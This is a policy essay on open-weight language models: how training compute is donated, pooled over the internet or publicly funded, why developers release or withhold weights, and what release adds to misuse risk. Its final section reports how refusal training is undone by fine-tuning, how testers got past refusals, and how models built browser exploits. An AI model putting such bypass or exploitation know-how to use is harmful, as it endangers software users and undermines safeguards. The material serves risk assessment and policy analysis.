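Some open models exist because a company donated the computing time to train them. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects and found that projects got compute through research credits and partnerships with hardware vendors, as well as from public supercomputers. Grassroots projects had particular trouble getting enough compute.

Ordinary research credits are far too small for training a large model. Google Cloud has offered academic staff up to $5,000 in credits, which would buy about 1,800 H100-hours at the October transaction price. A 10²⁵ FLOP training run would take about 3,800 such grants.

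Google's TPU Research Cloud is more generous, giving researchers free use of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, although Google can take many of them back at short notice. The table lists three models trained on the programme's TPUs. It also lists GPT-NeoX-20B, which the volunteer research group EleutherAI trained on chips from the cloud company CoreWeave. All four models were released under the Apache 2.0 licence.

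| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | 2021 | 6 billion | 402 billion | 1.5 × 10²² |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 2022 | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.8 × 10²² |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | Berkeley researchers | 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4 × 10²² |
| Marin 32B | group led from Stanford | 2025 | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

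Marin 32B used slightly more compute than Olmo 3 and about a fifth as much as Kimi K2.5. Renting Marin 32B's compute on H100s would cost about $2.4 million, so Google's gift was large for a university group but very small for Google. The Marin team also runs what it calls an open lab, publishing its experiments as it does them.

Google expects participants to share their research in papers, code, blog posts or some other form. The four projects chose to release their weights, although they could have met that condition without doing so.

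Donated chips can also take extra work to use. The AI lab at the National Library of Norway needed to convert PyTorch code to JAX, a Google programming framework commonly used on TPUs. Linåker and colleagues report that its staff did this with the company Hugging Face, after a lot of back and forth.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Pooling computers over the internet needs neither a landlord nor a donor, but it runs into a difficulty with the way training works. In the most common arrangement, called data parallelism, many chips train one model together:

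1. Each chip, or small group of chips, holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the next batch of text.
2. It calculates a gradient, which is a list with one number for every weight. The number gives the direction and size of the change that would improve the model's predictions on that text.
3. The chips exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every copy makes the same change to its weights, and the next batch begins.

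The chips may exchange data several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Inside a data centre, very fast cables connect them. Pluralis, a company that develops training over the internet, estimates in *Decentralized Training Looms* that the internet is 100 to 1,000 times slower.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. At an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one exchange of gradients would take about 8 days. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

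### Synchronising rarely and sending less

The most important fix is to exchange updates less often. With DiLoCo, a method researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 batches. The sites then combine their total changes and start again from the same weights. The copies drift apart between exchanges, but the loss in quality was small in the DiLoCo experiments.

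Developers can also send less data in each exchange. Quantisation rounds every number from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both lose information, so each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to later updates.

Exchanging updates once every 500 batches, at 4 bits per number, cuts the traffic by a factor of 4,000 and reduces Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years to about 15 months. Sending only a quarter of the numbers would reduce that to around four months. The calculation is idealised, because nobody has shown that all the savings hold at once for a model of that size.

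The method also gets worse as more sites join. Going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as losing a third of the compute would. Epoch AI extends this trend to 10,000 sites and gets a sixfold penalty, though it calls the extrapolation naive.

A home computer cannot hold a copy of a 671-billion-parameter model. Pluralis therefore splits the model into stages of a few layers each and gives each participant one stage. The participants pass intermediate results from one stage to the next. This method suits large models because making the layers twice as wide doubles the data that each participant sends but quadruples the calculation, so slow connections between participants matter less. Pluralis also compresses the intermediate results by a factor of up to 100.

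### The largest internet runs

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | finished 2024 |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | no final figure | up to 6 × 10²³ | unfinished in March 2026 |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, on its Templar network | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | reported March 2026 |
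| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | reported July 2026 |

Covenant-72B is the largest finished run in the table. Its developers let anyone join, whereas Prime Intellect and Nous Research approved their participants. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that the model was competitive with Llama 2 70B and with K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, both of which were trained on ordinary clusters. The models were trained on different data and different numbers of tokens, so the comparison is not fully controlled. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so matching it shows that the method works but leaves the model far from the frontier. The run used about a twelfth of Kimi K2.5's compute, an amount that would cost roughly $900,000 to rent.

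INTELLECT-1 gives some evidence on what the shortcuts cost in quality. Epoch AI estimates that it would score about 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, much the same as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from around the same time with similar compute. (GPT-5 scores 150.)

Pluralis-8B used cheaper hardware. *Agora* (2026) describes 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, joining and leaving over 40 days. On average, they did the work of about 19 H100s. Renting 19 H100s for the same period would cost around $50,000, so the run is useful as a demonstration but does not yet provide a significant amount of compute.

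Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because most of the work is generating attempts at problems, and those machines can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect post-trained QwQ-32B, an existing Alibaba model, on attempts generated by more than 800 nodes. It went back to a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project of the same kind.

### How far internet training could grow

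The largest of these runs in 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, they would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long, and expects the shortage of participating machines to be a bigger obstacle than slow connections.

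Epoch AI uses two existing networks to estimate how large training runs over the internet could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, it would provide 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, nearly twice EUROPA's estimated grant. The Bitcoin network has equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that training runs over the internet could grow 50- to 5,000-fold but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

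The upper end looks optimistic for open models in particular. Folding@home peaked during the 2020 pandemic, when volunteers had an obvious reason to help, and Bitcoin pays the owners of its machines. The trainers of a model that anyone can download for free have little to sell. Pluralis addresses this by ensuring that no participant ever has the full weights, so the contributors can own the model collectively and, presumably, charge for its use. That would pay for more chips, but the model would be open-weight only if the participants later assembled and published the full weights.

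Epoch AI also estimates the Templar network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which would be enough to train Kimi K2.5 in 75 days. This is hard to reconcile with the length of the Covenant-72B training run, which would have taken less than a week at that speed. The network either reached that speed only briefly or is slower than the estimate.

### Who decides on release

Outside government programmes, only rented clusters are now large enough to train a frontier model, and only companies that can commit to tens of thousands of chips for several years can rent them. A training run of GPT-5's estimated size would need about 21,000 H100s for 90 days and cost about $125 million, excluding experiments. A well-funded start-up can afford the 10²⁵ FLOP needed for a strong open-weight model if it can get a suitable contract. Training runs on donated and pooled compute have so far been much smaller.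 Public programmes therefore make the most difference to universities and non-profits, which cannot make long commitments, and much less to a company like Domyn.

None of these routes gives a public body a say over the weights. A cloud company rents out chips and lets its customer decide whether to release the model. Google sets the terms of its own donations. In a training run over the internet, such as Covenant-72B, every site that trains a full copy already has the weights, so one participant could publish them whatever the others wanted. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that such community runs have no central point of control. A government that wants conditions on release could rent the same commercial chips and pass them on to developers under a contract, as India does with its subsidised rentals, but that would be a form of public compute.

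## Who decides to release weights, and what public funding changes

The developer of a model normally decides whether to release its weights. The American AI Action Plan, in a passage that Interconnects quotes, calls the decision "fundamentally up to the developer". A government that supplies compute can make release a condition of the award. The EU did this in 2024, though its condition was weak.

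### The 2024 Large AI Grand Challenge

The Large AI Grand Challenge was a smaller forerunner of the competition that EUROPA won. According to Cineca's *“Large AI Grand Challenge” Apply now!*, it offered up to four winners €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours each, on LUMI or Leonardo, to use within 12 months. Only individual small or medium-sized companies could enter. AI-BOOST's *Large AI Grand Challenge* lists universities, research centres and consortia as ineligible, so the competition excluded many of the organisations most likely to publish a model anyway.

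According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, the organisers chose four companies from 94 proposals. Tilde in Latvia and Unbabel in Portugal work on translation, Lingua Custodia in France on language tools for finance, and Textgain in Belgium on detecting hate speech. A fifth company, Multiverse Computing in Spain, then received 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5. This was less than half the hours each of the others received, but MareNostrum's H100s are much faster than the chips in the other two machines. At 40% utilisation, each of the five awards provided about 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of Kimi K2.5's training compute.

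In return, each winner had to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters and then either release it under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish its research findings. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source excludes licences that forbid commercial use. The second option made the condition weak, because a company could publish a paper and keep its weights private.

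Tilde did more than the rules required. In September 2025 it released TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages, under a CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows commercial use as long as users credit Tilde. It had trained the model on LUMI with about 2 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the training took 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, around a third of what Tilde's hours on LUMI could supply.

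It is harder to tie a released model to the other four awards:

- Lingua Custodia, now called Dragon LLM, has published a base model of about 3 billion parameters, a tenth of the required size.
- Unbabel helped to build EuroLLM, but that project had its own grants of computing time. The largest of Unbabel's Tower+ translation models, from June 2025, is a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with a non-commercial licence.
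- Multiverse planned to train a model from scratch with "quantum-inspired" methods. It is better known for compressing models that other companies have trained, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.
- Textgain had a good reason to prefer a paper, since a model that recognises hate speech well may also write it well.

Five awards are too few to estimate how often such a condition leads to a release. If only Tilde's model counts, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from under 1% to 72%. Even if all five companies had released their models, the interval would start at 48%.

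The condition also does little to explain TildeOpen's release. Tilde could have met it with a paper or a non-commercial licence, so it must have had another reason to let businesses use the model. The 89 unsuccessful proposals would make a useful comparison. The prize changed little if the companies ranked just below the winners trained similar models on rented chips and released them.

### Why companies give weights away

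Some companies release weights because they sell something that people use alongside models. Nvidia sells chips, and anyone who runs a free model such as Nemotron needs hardware. Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, according to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026). Alibaba rents out cloud computing. Meta makes its money from advertising, and Mark Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 letter that releasing Llama did not undercut the company's revenue, because selling access to models was not its business.

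In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and 28 other companies and organisations asked American policymakers to support open weights. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they said that open weights strengthen competition in chips, cloud computing and applications, markets where many of them sell. Their statement is better evidence of the policy they want than of what they will release, since OpenAI signed it while keeping its best models closed.

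OpenAI has more to lose from releasing weights than Nvidia, because it sells access to its models. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a much stronger model, as a closed service. OpenAI could therefore reach customers who need to run a model on their own machines and still sell access to its main product.

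Chinese developers had another reason to release their weights. A foreign company that doesn't want to send its customers' data to a service in China can still run a Chinese model on servers in its own country. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

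Wide use can also improve the models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* describes a feedback loop in which adoption leads to improvements, which bring more adoption. Developers on Hugging Face had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by the time the commission published its paper. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave other reasons in a 2024 interview. He said that the company lost little by publishing and that engineers found it rewarding when others followed their work, which helps with recruitment.

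But a model's popularity does not pay for its developer's next training run. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified it. Moonshot wanted at least the publicity, since its licence for Kimi K2 required the largest commercial users to display the model's name.

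Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up, has built its whole business on open weights. According to The Decoder, it trained its largest model, Trinity Large, on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days. The run used 1.6 million GPU-hours, fewer than most Grand Challenge winners received, but on chips that could supply five or six times as much compute per hour. Dina reports that all of Arcee's 2025 models cost about $20 million, including salaries and data. The company had $30 million when it started. In September 2026 investors valued it at more than $1 billion, so a developer can finance a 400-billion-parameter open model privately, at least while investors are this enthusiastic.

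### Why companies keep some models closed

Once a developer releases a model's weights, any cloud provider can sell access to the model without having paid to train it. Competition between those providers pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, which leaves the developer little to cover its training costs. Interconnects says that the lack of business value is a large part of why so few American developers release open-weight models.

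A developer gives up the most by releasing weights when its model is better than anything else available for download. This would explain why Alibaba releases many smaller Qwen models but keeps some of its largest closed. It kept Qwen3-Max closed, and Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that it had launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. Alibaba says Qwen4-Max rivals the best American models. The smaller models still bring developers to Qwen, and those who want the strongest version have to pay Alibaba for it.

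Meta's retreat has several possible causes. *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, from the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, called Llama the basis for research in 2023 and 2024. By November 2025 it listed Meta among companies whose plans were unclear, and said Meta's priorities were changing. Llama 4 had disappointed users in April 2025. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that the risks of superintelligence would make Meta careful about what it chose to release. Safety may have been a real concern, but by then Meta was also spending far more on researchers and chips, and had more to lose by giving the results to competitors.

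Companies can also tighten the terms on models they release. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It adds that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. If it did, companies would no longer decide whether to release those models, regardless of who had paid for the compute.

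### How much the Chinese state pays

The leading Chinese models are the best evidence that companies will release strong models without public compute. But this evidence depends on the assumption that their developers did not rely on the state, and they did receive some state help.

The House committees say that leading Chinese developers absorb heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. Some of this support is clearly documented. Local-government funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu (now Z.ai) in 2025, and some cities offer vouchers for computing time. The State Council, China's cabinet, has also issued a directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

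None of this shows that the state paid to train any particular model. An investment in Zhipu is public money but not public compute, since the company can spend it on salaries or advertising. A city's voucher budget does not show which companies used the vouchers or what they trained. DeepSeek, at least, began with private resources. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought about 10,000 A100 chips before the United States restricted their export.

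Electricity is a small part of the cost of training, although cheap power is another common explanation for China's progress. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. If each H100 and its share of the cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, the 4 million GPU-hours for Kimi K2.5 would use 5.6 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $450,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 50% discount would save $225,000, or 2% of the $11 million it would cost to rent the chips. A voucher for half the rental price would save $5.5 million. Anyone investigating Chinese subsidies should therefore spend more time on vouchers than on power.

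Two other sources describe a shortage of compute in China. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Beijing supports the whole chain of AI development, including computing infrastructure, but that Chinese companies, especially start-ups, lack the scale of compute available to American competitors. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also refers to "significant compute constraints". A subsidy can lower the price of chips without increasing their supply, so state support and a shortage can coexist.

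This evidence does not show that Beijing pays for open models in order to make other countries dependent on them. The House committees quote researchers at a state academy who described cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" as a way to create lasting dependence. Those researchers may have been describing government policy, or presenting as strategy what the companies were doing for their own reasons. Alibaba and DeepSeek had plenty of commercial reasons to publish their models.

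The state probably made Chinese open models cheaper to develop and may have kept some loss-making developers in business. There is much less reason to think that DeepSeek or Moonshot released weights because a public body had supplied the chips.

### Genesis-Science-1

The American government has tried the opposite arrangement, in which a company supplies the compute and the state supplies almost everything else. On 22 July 2026, the Department of Energy and Arcee announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific research. It is the first model in the department's Genesis Open Models initiative, part of the Genesis Mission, a wider programme to speed up science with AI.

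According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), Arcee secures the compute, trains the model and releases it, while the national laboratories provide reviewed data, choose the research tasks, design the evaluations and check the results.

Much of the data comes from work that went wrong. Arcee wants simulations that stopped halfway, compiler errors and conflicting logs, because scientists often spend their days sorting out such problems. Developers will turn this material into "workbenches", training environments containing the code, tools and partial results of a real project. The model might have to repair an old Fortran program, restart a failed simulation and leave a record that another researcher can check. A start-up could not buy the national laboratories' decades of failed runs, although it could rent more chips.

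The model was still unfinished in early December 2026, and neither Arcee nor the department had announced its release. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) had promised a "trillion-parameter-class" model by the end of the year, with the weights, a technical report and public demonstrations. The schedule was tight because outside contributors had until 14 September to deliver the first data for post-training. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026), further rounds should follow about every three months, so some contributions may go into later models instead.

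Arcee can probably afford the training. If the model had a trillion parameters, used the same fraction of them for each token as Trinity Large does, and trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would take 2.7 million H100-hours and cost about $7 million at the October 2026 transaction price. Arcee reportedly raised at least $150 million in September.

The department will not get a fully open model from the arrangement. Contributors keep ownership of their data and set the terms for its use, and the promised release does not include the full training data. But the weights are enough for the department's main purpose, which is to give its laboratories a model that they can run on their own machines, keep unchanged for years and adapt to a specialised field.

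### What an American programme would cost

In August 2025, the ATOM Project called for a much larger effort in the United States, with several clusters of at least 10,000 H100-level chips each. It argues that a developer needs this many chips to run experiments while training a large model, and that splitting the investment into small projects would fail. It supports the National AI Research Resource as a way to give more researchers access, but says such programmes are not enough to produce leading models.

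The project does not convert its estimate into dollars. At $2.74 an hour per GPU, 10,000 H100s would cost $240 million a year to rent, so three clusters of that size would cost $720 million before salaries. At 40% utilisation, one cluster could supply 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, about ten times EUROPA's estimated grant. If experiments took 82% of that compute, as in some of Ai2's projects, the remaining 18% would be enough to train about four models on the scale of Kimi K2.5 each year.

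The estimate is too high for a developer that wants only one strong model. Arcee trained Trinity Large on the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s for a month, and Motif needed far less for Motif 3. But ATOM called for a group of laboratories that could compete with the best Chinese developers year after year. Its signatories include the heads of Ai2 and Prime Intellect, who know the costs better than most people but also have an interest in a large programme, because their organisations might receive some of the money.

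On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of the two House committees, made a similar appeal. IANS reports that they want a national effort to build American open-weight models. The highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models, and Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

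Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes a report whose 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative. Another recommendation would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. That ban could help American developers without giving them compute, because contractors would have to replace the Chinese models. A bill that Congress advanced in September also aims to increase demand, by promoting the use of American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

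DoorDash's evidence suggests that users would switch models if they had a suitable alternative. The company estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Since customers are not locked in, American developers need to offer a model that is as good and as cheap, and public money could help them do so.

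### What public compute adds

Public compute is not necessary for the release of strong open-weight models. Moonshot, OpenAI and Arcee all had commercial reasons to publish, and even on a generous estimate of Chinese subsidies, the two American companies remain examples of release without public compute. Public compute is not sufficient either, because a recipient can keep its weights private unless the terms require release, and the Grand Challenge's terms did not. It can still help, and how much depends on what the recipient would have done without it.

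The fifth premise concerns that difference. For release, it can be written as

additionality = chance of release with support − chance of release without it

Suppose a government gives a company compute worth $23 million, about the rental value of EUROPA's grant, and requires it to publish the weights. If the company had a 70% chance of training and releasing a similar model anyway, the grant raises the chance of a release by 30 percentage points, so each additional release costs $77 million on average. If the same grant went to a university that had only a 5% chance without it, each additional release would cost $24 million. The probabilities are invented, and the university might build a weaker model, but the example shows why a funder should not simply choose the applicant most likely to succeed.

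The table applies the same question to five real projects. Each entry in the last column is a judgement, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

| Project | Public contribution | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | supercomputer time and university staff | no comparable model |
| TildeOpen | about 10²⁴ FLOP and €250,000 | a smaller or later model |
| Ai2's OMAI | federal half of a $152 million award | open models, but with less compute |
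| EUROPA | about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | a similar model from Domyn, perhaps closed |
| Genesis-Science-1 | laboratory data, tasks and evaluation | a general Trinity model without the scientific training |

Apertus has the best claim to being a release that would not have happened without public funding. No company was likely to train a model on more than a thousand languages, respect every website's opt-out and publish the data. Ai2 had been releasing fully open models since 2024, before it received the OMAI award, so the award lets it train on a larger scale but does not explain why its models are open.

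In EUROPA's case, the release condition may matter more than the compute. The cluster Domyn is building could match the whole grant in under a month, so Domyn may not need public machines for much longer. But if it accepts the grant, it has to release the weights. The EU may in effect be trading compute for an open-weight licence, and whether that is worthwhile depends on whether Domyn would have published the model anyway.

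Timing can also remove most of the benefit. EUROPA's model is due in 2027, and by then people who want the strongest free model for coding will have newer Chinese and American ones. If EUROPA's model is weaker than those, it will add almost nothing for them. Its value would then have to come from better results in European languages, or from appealing to users who want a European developer.

Public support can also displace other spending. A company may save the money it would have spent on chips, in which case the public has paid for a model that would have been built anyway. Public projects also compete with one another for funds. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

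Evidence from older grants suggests that small awards to young companies help most. In a 2017 study, Sabrina Howell compared applicants just above and just below the cut-off for Energy Department research grants. An early award of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, while the larger follow-up grants had no such effect. Most of these were energy companies, so the comparison with AI is loose. But if the pattern held, public compute would help most by letting an unproven team show what it can do, after which private investors could pay for the larger training runs.

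The committee chairs object that state support lets Chinese developers offer models at prices American companies struggle to match. The same objection would apply to a large American programme, because a free model trained with public money could undercut Arcee, which has to earn back what it spends. A government could reduce this risk by paying for things that help every developer, such as scientific data, evaluations and fully documented research models, before it pays for a general model that competes with the ones companies already give away.

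## What releasing weights adds to the risk of misuse

A public programme that brings about an extra open-weight model also bears some responsibility for what criminals do with it. The safety argument against releasing a strong model has four premises:

1. Nobody can undo a release.
2. Users can remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can monitor them or cut them off.
3. The model gives real help to people trying to cause serious harm.
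4. This help exceeds what they can already get elsewhere.

When developers release the weights of almost any model, even a weak one, they can't take them back or control how people use them. Most of the disagreement is about how much a particular model helps a criminal and what the criminal could use instead.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Existing copies of a model remain after hosting sites take it down. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that users can also share weights over peer-to-peer networks, even if the developer objects. Limiting downloads to approved people gives little protection. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model in 2023, and the weights soon leaked.

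A released model can always do what it could on the day of its release. Within a year or so, defenders will have better tools and will have fixed many of the flaws it can find, but many organisations are slow to update their software. The largest open-weight models are too big for most people to run, but hosting companies sell access to them by the token. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested several models on a long simulated cyberattack. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one attempt cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

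UK AISI also counts irreversibility as a benefit of releasing weights, since users get a model that no provider can change or withdraw. But irreversibility makes mistakes harder to correct. If a company learns a month after launch that its model is dangerous, it can shut down a hosted service, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Delaying the release of weights is therefore worthwhile if the developer is likely to learn something in the meantime. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

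### Safeguards and monitoring

Developers protect closed models with filters, account bans and training to refuse dangerous requests. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and UK AISI calls such training "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that a few hundred training steps or fewer consistently undid the existing ones.

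Testers of recent models have hardly needed to remove safeguards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past these refusals without altering the model. A team from Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack a web browser and met no refusals from any provider, including the model's developer, Z.ai. The team described its work as a security exercise, but its requests were otherwise the same as a real attacker's.

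Defenders of open release reply that the safeguards on closed models fail too. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safer without checking how well its safeguards work. Honest security testers and criminals also make many of the same requests, so even an attentive provider will miss some misuse.

Some evidence suggests that closed models' safeguards are nonetheless much stronger. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and they chose the attacks, so this is weak evidence that Claude is hard to misuse. Their finding about GLM-5.3 is more convincing because Epoch AI's team found the same. A closed provider can also fix a failure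 for all its users at once, and its logs may help the police afterwards.

Companies that host open-weight models can do some monitoring. They know which model each customer is running and could look for signs of misuse, as Kapoor and colleagues note. Epoch AI's team used such companies, so a host could in principle have stopped it. But a customer turned away by one host can try another or rent chips directly. Monitoring would therefore require nearly all hosts to take part, and it would still miss anyone with a private cluster.

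The International AI Safety Report 2026 accepts that releasing weights is permanent and leads to a loss of safeguards and monitoring, but it also says open-weight models have large benefits, especially for people with few resources.

### Evidence from cyberattacks

The best public evidence on whether open-weight models help with serious harm comes from tests of their hacking ability. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

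ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a recent flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model learns about the flaw and tries to build a working attack, earning credit for each stage it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

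In the other test, The Last Ones, a model has to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

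Real networks are harder targets than the simulated one, which had no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately included. The testers had also switched off the safeguards on the American models, so the results compare what the models can do, not what a criminal could get from each. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the harder of Irregular's test suites.

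Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 is closer to real crime because it used actual releases of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes some security fixes before sending them to users, and an attacker can study a fix to learn about the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took at most two days to develop and cost about $1,000 in compute. A user only had to visit a web page, and the attacker could then read files on the user's computer.

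The team's whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including the test environment and early trials, so a criminal starting from nothing would need more than $1,000 for the first attack. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of compute. Ament and colleagues do not claim that open-weight models favour attackers over defenders in general. They told Mozilla about another flaw that the most recent attacks depended on, and Mozilla fixed it in the next release.

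Even with these limits, the result matters because the model did the technical work for a serious attack, on a browser with about 200 million users. The test does not show how many criminals are doing the same.

### Evidence from biology

The evidence on biological weapons is much more limited. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, so controls at later stages could matter more.

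Those studies tested models far weaker than today's. By 2025, some closed developers were taking precautions. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make such weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology. Kimi K3 scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than GPT-5, which came out soon after those two models. If biological ability has kept pace with general ability, anyone can now download a model beyond the level at which Anthropic and OpenAI decided they needed stronger protections.

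That condition is very uncertain, because a model's index score can rise when it gets better at coding, which doesn't make it better at helping someone grow viruses, and a company can take precautions without having measured the danger. The comparison with web search may also have missed some of the help a model gives, since one that can work out why an experiment failed offers more than facts. A convincing test would give novices real laboratory tasks, with and without a current open-weight model, and compare how far they got. Until there are good results from such tests, the case that open-weight models help with biological attacks depends mostly on inference, while the evidence that they help with hacking comes from demonstrations.

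### What marginal risk means

A model can help criminals without making them more dangerous than they already were. Kapoor and colleagues therefore look at marginal risk, the extent to which deliberate misuse of open models adds to the danger society already faces from closed foundation models or older technologies such as web search. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models.) For a single release, this can be written as

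marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The difficult part is the second term. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating the difference, one type of misuse at a time:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that would exist without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
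5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposed steps for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. It checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. It judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. It judged the risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let people with no technical skill make pictures of a specific person, and many of these models run on a laptop or phone.

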